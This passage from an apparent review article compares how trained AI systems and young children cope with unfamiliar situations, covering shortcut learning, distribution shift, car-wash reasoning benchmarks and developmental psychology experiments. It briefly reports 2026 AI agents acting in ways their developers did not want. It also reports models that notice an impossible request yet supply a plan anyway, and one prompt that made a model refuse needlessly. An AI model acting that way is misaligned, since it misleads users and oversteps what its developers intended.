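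Outsiders have had little chance to test Cyc. Chaudhri and colleagues note that its owners restrict access and that the open version contained only a small fraction of its knowledge. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), in its account of Cyc's lukewarm reception, suggests that this secrecy may have kept other researchers away. Lenat himself came to favour joining language models to a system like Cyc, whose reasoning people can check step by step, as he and Marcus proposed in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023).

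Forty years of work on one project did not demonstrate a cure for brittleness. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that written facts could never capture everyday know-how, but one project's failure is not enough to prove him right.

### Programs that went beyond their designers

The premise that a system can do only what its designers foresaw is harder to defend for programs that learn. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a checkers program that had learned to play better than he did after eight to ten hours of play. Samuel gave it the rules of the game and a list of features that might matter, such as control of the centre of the board. He did not specify how much weight each feature deserved, or even whether it was good or bad for a player. The program scored each position by adding up the weighted features. It then looked several moves ahead, compared its first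 score with the one it reached there, and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference.

Samuel could not have told the program which moves to make, because he could not find moves that good himself, but he still agreed with Lovelace. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Science* that machines can transcend some of their designers' limitations, which may make them both effective and dangerous. Samuel rejected this argument in the same journal a few months later. He wrote that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

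Wiener and Samuel were largely talking about different things. Wiener was concerned that designers may be unable to predict what a machine does, or to follow it quickly enough to intervene, while Samuel was concerned with where its rules and goals come from. Both points apply to Samuel's own program, because he gave it its rules and goals but could not always predict what it would do.

AlphaGo is a more famous example. DeepMind, a company owned by Google, built it to play the board game Go. The engineers first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved the system by having it play against itself. In March 2016 it played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would rarely play at that stage. Some expert commentators suspected a mistake,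 but AlphaGo won the game. It had calculated that a human player would choose the move about once in 10,000 times.

AlphaGo did not get the move from human players, whose recorded games counted against it, or from its designers, who were far weaker at Go than the system was. But the engineers had prepared it for exactly these rules, this board and the aim of winning. Two games later, Lee's 78th move was also unexpected. AlphaGo misjudged the position, played several poor moves and lost. A system can therefore find a move no designer would have thought of and still respond badly to an opponent's unusual move.

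GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, was less tied to fixed tasks. Tom Brown and his colleagues at OpenAI found that it could often pick up a task without further training from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it to continue. In one test, they defined an invented verb, to "farduddle", as jumping up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence using it. GPT-3 produced one about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing farduddles. The word was new to the model, but its training text certainly included sentences about excited children.

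The team also tested GPT-3 on arithmetic, which nobody had programmed into it. Given 50 worked examples in its prompt, the model answered about 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions correctly. To check whether it had memorized the answers, the researchers searched its training text for the test problems and found 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. Such a search can miss a sum written in an unusual form, but memorization alone is unlikely to explain such high scores. On five-digit problems, accuracy fell to about 10%, and some of the errors were failures to carry a one.

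### What the designers have to foresee

A defender of the premise can reply that the designers of these systems foresaw their general abilities, and that the surprising results are instances of those abilities. Samuel intended his program to improve at checkers, and DeepMind wanted a strong Go player. Brown's team built GPT-3 partly to find out whether a larger model would be better at learning from its prompt.

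The claim that a system can do only what its designers foresaw is false if it means that they must foresee each particular act. DeepMind's engineers did not foresee move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, and the Analytical Engine that Ada Lovelace described would have calculated numbers that nobody knew beforehand.

If the designers have to foresee only the learning procedure, the premise is true of these systems, because people wrote the procedures that adjust their weights. But it then has almost no bearing on whether the systems are brittle. Someone who teaches a child to read foresees reading, and the child may go on to understand a book the teacher has never heard of. People can likewise design the whole learning procedure and still produce a system that copes with many situations nobody considered. Samuel's point about where a program's rules come from can be correct without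 giving any reason to expect the program to fail.

The premise is more useful to the argument if it means that designers must have foreseen the kind of act. Placing a stone on a Go board is a kind of act DeepMind planned for, and AlphaGo could do nothing else. It could not have explained the rules to a beginner or picked a stone up off the floor. Read this way, the premise fits MYCIN, Samuel's program and AlphaGo well. It fits GPT-3 less well, because the engineers did not prepare it separately for each task users can prompt it to do. They did foresee that it would continue text, but "continuing text" covers so many activities that calling it one kind of act makes the premise nearly empty again. Chollet's developer-aware generalization requires a similar decision about how different a situation must be to count as new.

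The argument about children must therefore use the same reading throughout. The fact that people wrote the learning procedure is no reason to expect a system to fail in unfamiliar situations, so the argument needs a different premise to reach its conclusion.

A system that does things its designers did not foresee may also do things they do not want. Wiener warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot easily interfere with should be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. In 2026 developers reported AI agents acting in ways the developers had neither planned nor wanted.

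### The weaker premise

A weaker version of the First premise is consistent with all these cases: a system's training data, objective and built-in assumptions limit how well it can perform. The objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve, such as the chance of winning a game. Hand-written programs like MYCIN have no training data, so they are limited by their rules and by the list of things those rules can mention.

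Samuel's program could reweight the features on his list but could not invent new ones, a limit he recognized. AlphaGo's objective was to win, so a large victory counted no more than a narrow one. GPT-3's objective was to predict text, which rewards a likely continuation even when it is false. Its training data also limited it, but not strictly to the examples it had seen. It could add numbers it had probably never seen together, but it failed when the numbers were longer. A system may also learn a cue that works in the training data and fails elsewhere.

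The examples of the stuck ring and the first snowfall showed that a system's limits need not match what its designers foresaw, so knowing what the designers had in mind is a poor way to predict where the system will fail.

The weaker premise does not by itself separate machines from young children, because a child's abilities also depend on experience, goals and whatever is present at birth. If children handle unfamiliar situations better, their limits must be wider or lie in different places, and establishing that requires measurement.

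## Why trained systems fail in unfamiliar conditions

A model's training data limit it because of what training measures. The procedure lowers the model's average error on a set of examples, and that average depends on which kinds of example the set contains and how common each kind is, in other words on the training distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write the quantity as

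R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with cases (X, Y) drawn from P

Here P is the training distribution, X is an input such as a photograph, Y is the correct answer and f(X) is the model's answer. The function ℓ measures how wrong an answer is, and E denotes the average. If ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, R_P is the share of wrong answers.

In use, the model meets cases from a different distribution, P′, and its users care about a different average:

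R_P′(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with cases (X, Y) drawn from P′

The difference between P and P′ is a distribution shift. Engineers usually check a model on examples they held back at random before training. Because these examples also come from P, they give a good estimate of R_P but not of R_P′.

The first formula does not ensure that the second average is low. If no training photograph shows a snowman, two models that disagree only about snowmen have the same training error, R_P. But if one photograph in 50 under P′ shows a snowman, a model that gets every snowman wrong has an error rate of at least 2% on P′, however well it did in training. Rare cases also have little influence on training error. A kind of scene that makes up one training photograph in 100,000 can change it by at most 0.001 percentage points.

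Many models do well even when conditions differ from those in training, because the features they rely on often still predict the right answer. Models fail when those features are predictive only in training.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but is not what makes the answer right. The best-known example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is a network that recognizes cows on grass but not on a beach.

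Suppose engineers collect 1,000 photographs of cows and 1,000 of camels. Of the cows, 950 stand on grass and 50 on sand, and for the camels it is the other way round. One possible classifier ignores the animal, calling anything on grass a cow and anything on sand a camel:

training accuracy = (950 + 950) / 2,000 = 95%

The classifier will also score about 95% on held-back photographs. On a beach, it labels every cow a camel, so its accuracy on cows there is 0%. If half the animals on the beach are camels, its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

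Suppose the classifier can also use the animal's shape, which gives the right answer 94% of the time on any background and is wrong the rest of the time because some animals are partly hidden. When shape and background disagree, the background is right slightly more often (in 5.7% of all training photographs, compared with 4.7% for shape). The most accurate rule for combining the two therefore follows the background every time and ignores shape. Compared with using shape alone, this rule is one percentage point more accurate in training but 44 points less accurate on the beach. If shape had been right 96% of the time, the most accurate rule would have followed shape, and the classifier would have worked on the beach.

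Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. The network learned to use location. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the researchers moved the objects. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that the rule was about shape, which is what people expect. A convolutional network, a common design for images, could not have taken this shortcut, so what a system learns depends on its built-in assumptions as well as its data.

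Shortcuts also occur in medicine. One network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from others. Geirhos and colleagues explain that it had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. D'Amour and colleagues describe a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious patches. The ink was real evidence, because a doctor may have known things that the photograph did not show. But the ink may be missing when a program is used to help doctors decide which patches are suspicious.

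Animals take shortcuts too. In one experiment, rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. They had seemed to be telling apart subtle colours, which surprised researchers because rats see colour poorly. Psychologists who test children have to rule out such cues, as engineers do.

### Equal scores and different failures

In the cow example, suppose shape and background each predict the correct label exactly 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only shape and one that uses only background then have the same training error, and a held-back test can't distinguish them. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return many models with similar error on the training distribution. Some of these models may handle a shift well and others badly, and nothing in the training process selects for the better ones.

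What a model learns can depend on the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary details of training, including the model's starting values. D'Amour and colleagues trained models to recognize images, analyse medical scans, process language and make predictions from health records. Within each application they varied only details like the seed, which did not change the ordinary test score. They then ran stress tests, such as testing the models on altered images or data from a different instrument. In every application, models with equal test scores behaved differently in the stress tests.

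These differences distinguish underspecification from the skin-cancer case. If the data had forced every accurate model to use a shortcut, all the copies should have failed in the same way. When the copies differ, the same process might have produced a robust model, and D'Amour and colleagues found that steering training towards such a model need not lower its score on ordinary tests. But engineers have to know what to steer towards, which again depends on the designers' foresight. A stress test on beaches will reveal the fault only if somebody thinks of beaches.

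### Reworded problems and changed rules

Language models learn from text in which a familiar question usually comes with a familiar answer, so they can answer by recognizing the wording instead of working through the question. Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* gives an example from the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. When asked whether ten kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers is heavier, ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same. That answer is correct for a trick question that compares one kilo of each and appears many times on the Web.

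*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested models on familiar tasks with changed rules. One task was addition in base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 62 is 89, but in base nine the units add up to nine and carry, which brings the next column to nine as well, so the answer is 100. A model that had learned the general procedure for carrying should manage both. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), there were 11 such tasks, and the models included GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2. The researchers separately checked whether each model had understood the new rule.

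The models did substantially worse under the changed rules, even when they passed that check. They still mostly scored above chance, so they had not just memorized answers. The results suggest that their skill is partly general but works best under the usual conditions. Most adults would also make more mistakes in base nine, so a lower score does not by itself distinguish a model from a person.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made smaller changes, altering the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. In one version they also added an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five kiwis. The irrelevant remarks reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

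The models in both studies are now old. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models for a similar fault, but it uses different problems, so its scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. It contains 1,145 requests that sound like ordinary planning problems but involve something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that make a calculation seem appropriate. To pass, a model has to point out the impossibility and not supply a plan that ignores it.

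The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the items, while GPT-5.5 passed 45.5% and MiniMax-M2.7 passed 8.8%. The fault therefore persists in some of 2026's leading models. These figures don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers repeatedly rewrote the requests and kept the versions that made a strong model fail.

Unlike MYCIN's failures, some of these did not come from missing knowledge. In 13% to 44% of items, depending on the model, the model mentioned the problem but went along with the request anyway. When Wu and colleagues asked about such cases outside the original task, the models could often state the relevant fact, which is unsurprising because they had already mentioned the problem. Adding more facts, as Cyc's builders did, would therefore not fix this kind of failure.

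### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In the original post, four chat assistants all recommended walking.

Four replies are weak evidence, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports a larger trial by Opper, a company that sells access to models. Asked once each, 11 of the 53 models correctly chose driving. Asked ten times each, only five chose it every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 chose it seven times out of ten, and 33 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, never did. In the single trial, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving for a strange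 reason, arguing that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes. In the ten repeats, it made the same argument each time but concluded that the user should walk.

Even ten correct answers in a row can be luck. A model that gets the question wrong a quarter of the time would answer correctly all ten times in about one of every 18 series.

Wunderlich also reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people chose driving when given the same two options. They were answering quickly and may not have been paying much attention, but the figure is still a useful check on the claim that any human would get the question right. No young children took the test, and many of them would not know what a car wash is.

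*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the main systematic study, points out that a model's recommendation to drive to a car wash is ambiguous evidence. The model might have recognized that the car needs to be there, or it might just tend to recommend driving. Changing the errand helps separate these explanations. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, they should walk. If the model still recommends driving, its original answer probably didn't depend on where the car had to be.

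With seven models whose internal probabilities are open to inspection, the researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model favours walking at distance d. For a trip to a coffee shop, the score should fall as the distance grows. For the car wash it should stay below zero at every distance, because nobody can wash a car that they left at home. Instead, the car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee-shop curve in all seven models, only lower:

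s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ, where δ is negative

The models thus weighed the need for the car against the distance, when that need should have settled the question. Six of them recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving throughout, but it also leaned further towards driving as the distance grew. It gave the right answer because it had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop ten metres away. A likely explanation is that the models learned distance as a shortcut, because short distances usually go with walking in the training text, but the study measured their behaviour and not its cause.

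Li and colleagues then tested ten models on 100 pairs of everyday questions. The two questions in each pair differ by a few words at most, but only one involves an unstated requirement, so their right answers are opposite. One pair differs only in whether the object is a couch or a lamp. The researchers measured each model's selectivity, which is how often it chose the cautious option when the requirement applied minus how often it did so when the requirement was absent. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always picks the cautious option scores 0.

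| | Cautious option, requirement applies | Cautious option, requirement absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth on selectivity, but it would have ranked first and looked perfect on a test with only the first kind of question. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the human raters, who were adults. The raters' score is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose which questions to keep.

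Questions like the car wash, in which an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. When the cautious option was needed, the models chose it 73% of the time on these questions, compared with 92% or more on questions with other requirements. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. The tests used the commercial models as they stood in July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. Opper's later polls are less informative because they appear to record one answer per model. In one, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models chose walking and 12 chose driving. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving and GPT-5.5 chose walking.

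### Broader data

People who expect AI systems to become less brittle usually point to broader training data, longer reasoning or learning during use, which act on different parts of the mechanism behind these failures.

Broader data change P, the training distribution. In the cow example, suppose the engineers add enough photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass that only 60% of each animal's photographs show it on its usual ground. The background rule now scores 60% in training and shape still scores 94%, so training favours shape. Adding a million photographs in the old proportions would change nothing, because the background rule would still be right 95% of the time. This is why Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that larger datasets don't remove shortcuts by size alone. The new examples have to break the link between the cue and the answer.

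Adding a famous failure to the training data may correct little more than that failure. *Deep Learning with Python* describes maintaining language models as a game of whack-a-mole, in which developers fix failing questions one at a time and the models fail again when those questions change slightly. The car wash question is a natural test of this claim because it and its answer are now all over the Web. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised some scores, but if so, it did not help the models much with the question about the tyre shop across the street.

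Chollet goes further in the textbook, writing that scaling up has brought no progress on adapting to novelty or on sensitivity to wording. Newer results are hard to reconcile with this claim. A 2026 model matches adult raters on pairs of questions that differ by a word or two, so at least on that test, it is not highly sensitive to wording in the way he describes.

### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning changes how a model processes a question without changing its training distribution. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before answering, and each step becomes part of the text they use to produce the next. If one step includes the fact that the car must be at the car wash, the final answer can take that into account. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, company scientist Chris Hay says that the models that fail are typically small or have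 this "thinking" switched off.

Opper's trial partly supports him. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten, and the non-reasoning version was never right. But Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right, while the ordinary Sonar Pro was right four times.

Instructing a model to reason can greatly change how often it answers a particular question correctly. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times in each of several conditions. The model never answered the bare question correctly. When the prompt told it to set out the situation, task, action and result in turn, it was right 85% of the time, probably because stating the goal made it consider the car. Giving it facts about the car instead, including where it was parked, raised the score to only 30%.

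The remedy was also brittle. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the same instructions on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. They produced the right answer in all 100 trials when used alone, but when they were placed inside two versions of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products, they produced it in 0 of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with the other.

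In the study by Li and colleagues, such instructions had little effect across many questions. Asking four models to think step by step changed their selectivity by no more than 0.013 in either direction. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction produced a reliable gain, and it was small. Some of these models already reason at length by default, so asking them to think step by step may have added little.

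By contrast, Wu and colleagues report that prompting alone closes much of the gap. Their scoring may explain the difference. All of their requests contain a trap, so an instruction that made a model cautious about every request would raise its score. Li and colleagues saw such indiscriminate caution in DeepSeek R1 when they told it to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was missing. It chose the cautious option unnecessarily far more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy on the questions with a real requirement barely changed, so a test of only those questions would not have shown the harm.

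Training a model to reason is a stronger intervention than asking it to, but it can still fail if the training questions can be answered without reasoning. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined eight popular datasets of stories followed by questions about what the characters think or intend, and found such shortcuts in four. In one of the four, a simple rule about where an object was when a certain character left the scene gave the right answer 95% of the time, with no need to consider anyone's beliefs.

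The researchers then trained a small model to write out its reasoning, rewarding it for correct final answers. On a dataset with shortcuts, its score rose from 62.0% to 94.3%, but on a different set of stories it fell from 43.6% to 35.3%. The second set has its own shortcut, so it is an imperfect measure of understanding. On a dataset without detected shortcuts, the model trained to reason scored 89.1%, compared with 83.1% for one trained to answer directly, and it also generalized better to unfamiliar kinds of story. Longer reasoning thus seems to help most when the training questions can't be answered without it.

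### Learning during use

In the textbook, Chollet says models struggle with novelty partly because developers fix their parameters at the end of training. A model must then handle the new distribution, P′, using what it learned from the training distribution, P. Learning during use would let it adapt to P′ directly.

Today's language models can do something similar without changing those values, by keeping a record of earlier attempts in the conversation. The function f stays the same, but its input now includes what happened last time. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested this with a real Toyota Corolla in September 2026. Four general-purpose models received images from the car's cameras and sent it steering and speed commands. The task was to drive slowly around a course of cones in a car park, and each model had up to three attempts within one conversation.

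Two of the four models improved substantially between attempts. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, but no other attempt by any model got past the halfway point. With so few attempts, luck may explain part of the improvement. Longer reasoning also had a disadvantage, because the car could keep moving while the model worked out its next command. At two metres per second, the car would travel 20 metres along the course during ten seconds of reasoning. Whatever a model learns from its attempts is in the record of the conversation, so it would have to start over in a new conversation without that record.

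## How young children handle new situations and where they fail

The third premise of the argument is that young children handle unforeseen situations well. Decades of psychology experiments support this premise for some abilities and contradict it for others. A four-year-old can figure out how an unfamiliar machine works from a few trials, but will probably not think of bending a pipe cleaner into a hook.

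### What infants expect of objects

Babies can't answer questions, so psychologists time how long they look at an event. Moore, Oakes and colleagues explain in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* that infants look longer at events that appear to violate how the world normally works than at events they expect. Researchers can therefore infer what infants expected from differences in looking time.

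In a classic experiment that Renée Baillargeon published in 1987, infants aged four and a half months watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. She then placed a box behind it. In one event, the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped at 112 degrees, where the box would block it. In the other, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full swing, although they had already seen that movement many times. Other infants who saw the same two movements without a box showed no such preference, so the first group was not just attracted to the larger movement.

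Critics replied that infants who are not yet bored often prefer what is familiar, and that adding a box might revive their interest in the familiar swing. One looking-time experiment can rarely settle such a dispute, but experiments with quite different set-ups support the same conclusion. Moore and colleagues summarize them as showing that infants of 12 months or younger expect objects to persist when hidden, to fall under gravity, to change their motion only on contact, and not to occupy the same space. Infants readily apply these expectations to objects they have never seen, which is the kind of robustness the argument attributes to them.

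Elizabeth Spelke and other psychologists explain such results by core knowledge, the hypothesis that infants begin with a few built-in systems for objects, agents, number and space. The hypothesis also predicts limits. In 2000, Fei Xu and Spelke reported that six-month-olds could tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12, which suggests that they compare large numbers by ratio. Two years later, Lisa Feigenson and her colleagues had 10- and 12-month-olds watch an adult put crackers one at a time into two containers. The infants usually crawled to the container with more crackers when the choice was one or two, or two or three, but they chose at random between two and four. The usual explanation is that the system for objects can track only about three things at once. Engineers would call a machine brittle if it could tell two crackers from three but failed when the difference was larger.

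Other psychologists think infants learn these expectations in their first months. That dispute matters to machine designers, but less to the Third premise, which is about how well children cope, not why. Either way, infants seem to share a good deal of knowledge about objects, contrary to Downes's view that there is no common core.

### Working out an unfamiliar machine

Psychologists study how children learn about causes using a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects are on top of it. The experimenter tells the child that blickets make the machine go. The child has never seen the machine before and can't tell which objects are blickets by looking at them.

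In 2001, Alison Gopnik and her colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds two blocks, A and B, in one of two sequences:

| | Block A alone | Block B alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | Works once | Fails once | Work twice |
| Two causes | Works three times | Fails once, then works twice | Not tried |

In both sequences, the machine lit up on two of the three occasions when B was on it. A learner that only counted how often this happened would judge B the same way in both. The children were much more likely to call B a blicket in the two-cause sequence, apparently because A could explain every time the machine lit up in the other sequence. Counting would have been a shortcut, like identifying a cow by the grass, and most of the children avoided it. In another experiment, children used the same kind of evidence to decide which block to remove to stop the machine.

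Even younger children can find a more abstract rule. In Smithsonian magazine's *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?* (2019), Gopnik describes a version in which two red blocks set off the machine but a green and a yellow block do not. From one or two examples, 18-month-olds work out that the objects have to match, and then choose two objects of the same shape. Gopnik claims that young children are the best learners in the universe, but adds that they are "dramatically bad at planning and decision making".

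Children also look for evidence when they don't have enough. In 2007, Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz showed preschoolers a box with two levers and two pop-up toys. Some children saw an adult press both levers at once, and both toys popped up, so it was unclear which lever did what. Others saw the levers work separately. The experimenter then brought out a second box and let the children play for a minute. Children who had seen the levers work separately preferred the new box, while those who had seen them pressed together spent more time with the old one. *BABYREASONINGBENCH* (Dhole, 2026), which reviews experiments like these as a basis for testing small language models, reports that some preschoolers also isolate one variable at a time without being told to.

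Young children can use simple tools in unfamiliar problems too. In *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours*, Reindl, Beck and colleagues (2016) gave children aged two to three and a half 12 problems based on how apes use tools. Children used tools without a demonstration in 11 of them. This shows that toddlers don't need to see every use of a tool first, though it doesn't mean that a typical child solved 11 problems.

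Inexperience is sometimes an advantage. *Where innovations flourish*, a review of how children in hunter-gatherer societies learn, cites experiments in which five-year-olds were better than older children and adults at considering unusual causes or new uses for an object. Knowing what the object is normally for may hold older people back.

### Errors that disappear with age

Infants also make some errors predictably. In Jean Piaget's A-not-B task, an adult hides a toy in place A several times and the infant finds it. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches, and after a short delay the infant reaches for A again. Adele Diamond followed infants month by month and reported in 1985 that the delay needed to cause this error grew from under 2 seconds at seven and a half months to over 10 seconds at 12 months. József Topál and his colleagues found in 2008 that ten-month-olds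 made the error less often if the adult hid the toy without looking at or speaking to them. Some infants may therefore take the hiding as a lesson about where the toy belongs, which would make the error partly a side effect of learning from adults.

Toddlers sometimes treat miniature objects as if they were full-sized. In a study published in 2004, Judy DeLoache and her colleagues let 54 children aged 18 to 30 months play with a large slide, a chair and a car they could ride in, then replaced these with tiny copies. Some children seriously tried to go down the slide, sit on the chair or force a foot through the car's door. Nearly half made such a scale error at least once. They could see how small the objects were, since they adjusted their grip to fit. The sight of a car seems to have triggered the usual action before they took its size into account.

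Three-year-olds have a similar problem with rules. In a card-sorting task, they first sort picture cards by colour, for example putting red trucks with other red things, and then the experimenter asks them to sort the same cards by shape. Most three-year-olds keep sorting by colour, even right after correctly answering a question about the new rule. Most children can switch by about age five. Diamond, Carlson and Beck describe one explanation, that a three-year-old who has been thinking of a truck as a red thing finds it hard to ignore the colour and think of it as a truck. They found that children switched more easily when the colour was on the card's background instead of on the picture.

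Before about age four, children also tend to fail when a story requires them to keep track of someone's mistaken belief. In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy called Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. Asked where Maxi would look for the chocolate, none of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly in both versions of the story, compared with 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Younger children usually point to where the chocolate really is.

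These errors are evidence against the third premise, but they don't always show that the child lacks the relevant ability. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when an adult searched in a way that did not fit her false belief. Later attempts to repeat such findings have had mixed results. If the original result is right, infants can form expectations about what a mistaken person will do long before they can answer questions about it.

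When a child passes one version of a task and fails another, psychologists often conclude that the difficulty of the second version hid the child's ability. When a language model does the same, critics usually conclude that it is brittle. Both can be right, since a child may have an ability and still be unable to use it reliably. But robustness depends on what the child or model does when conditions change. A three-year-old who knows the new sorting rule but still follows the old one is not being robust, and neither is a model that mentions a problem with a request and then ignores the problem.

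### Making a hook

Young children do strikingly badly at one tool-making task. *Making tools isn't child's play* (Beck, Apperly and colleagues, 2011) adapted it from a task that a crow called Betty had solved by bending a wire. In the version described in *Why do Children Lack the Flexibility to Innovate Tools?* (Cutting, Apperly and Beck, 2011), the child sees a clear upright tube, 22 centimetres tall and 4 centimetres wide, with a small bucket at the bottom. The bucket has a wire handle and contains a sticker, which the child may keep if they can get it out. A straight pipe cleaner and a piece of string are on the table, and the child has one minute.

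Most adults bend the end of the pipe cleaner and lift out the bucket. Few young children do. The table combines these results with those in Neilson, Cutting and Tecwyn (2026), in *Can object exploration or explanation-generation facilitate innovative problem-solving in 5–7-year-olds?*, which also reviews earlier experiments:

| Age | Made a hook without help | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 7% | Beck and colleagues, 2011 |
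| 4–5 | 7% (3 of 44) | Cutting and colleagues, second experiment |
| 5–6 | 36% | Beck and colleagues, 2011 |
| 5–7 | 48% (of 83) | Neilson and colleagues |
| 6–7 | 42% (20 of 48) | Cutting and colleagues, second experiment |
| 8–9 | 60–65% | Earlier studies reviewed by Neilson and colleagues |
| Adults | 100% | Beck and colleagues, 2011 |

Success rates vary between groups of children. Neilson and colleagues mention one study in which 44% of four- and five-year-olds succeeded. Still, the finding that success rates are low has held up well. *After a decade of tool innovation, what comes next?* (Rawlings, 2022), a review of this research, reports low rates in more than a dozen countries, and almost a third of 11-year-olds in the original experiments failed.

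Several simple explanations for the children's failure don't fit the evidence. Almost all of them make a hook after watching an adult bend one, so they are not too clumsy. They also recognize that a hook is useful. Rawlings reports that 80% of children aged three to seven chose a hooked pipe cleaner over a straight one. Cutting and colleagues considered whether children thought they weren't allowed to bend the materials, but telling some of them that they could make something with the materials made no difference. Most of the unsuccessful children didn't keep repeating one bad idea either, although the four- and five-year-olds did so more often than the older ones.

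Cutting and colleagues suggest that children struggle because they can see the materials and the goal but have to come up with the steps that connect them. Hints about the shape help somewhat, but they can also mislead. In her draft chapter *Why do children lack flexibility when making tools?*, Cutting describes an experiment in which 45% of children aged three to five made a working tool when a hook shape was visible on the material, compared with 14% when it was not. In an experiment described in *Is tool modification more difficult than innovation? (2019)*, children did worse with a hook that was too big for the tube than with straight pipe cleaners. Neilson and colleagues tried encouraging children to explore the materials or explain their ideas, and neither helped. Rawlings concludes that researchers still have no widely accepted explanation for the difficulty.

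Children remember how to make a tool after an adult has shown them. In *Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?*, Beck, Cutting and colleagues (2014) returned to a school after three months and repeated the task. Without any new help, 71% of the younger children made a hook, compared with none at the first visit, when they were four to five. Among those who had been five to six, the figure rose from 16% to 68%. The experiment had no untrained group, but three months of growing up could hardly explain such a large change.

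The children's memory of the solution was fairly specific. They could usually make another hook when the tube and pipe cleaner had a different size, shape or colour, though children under five were less consistent. But in a group of 146 children aged four to seven, with the same tube and the same goal, seeing a hook made from a pipe cleaner did not help them make one by joining pieces of wooden dowel, or the other way round.

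Rawlings thinks the field has relied too much on the hook task, but other tool problems are also hard for children. In *Children’s limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task*, Colbourne, Auersperg and Beck (2024) found that children of every age tested, from four to nine, struggled to use tools in an unfamiliar way to move a sticker. This result and the toddlers' success on the problems based on ape behaviour suggest that young children are better at finding a use for an object than at designing or coordinating tools.

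### Five boxes and a misleading teacher

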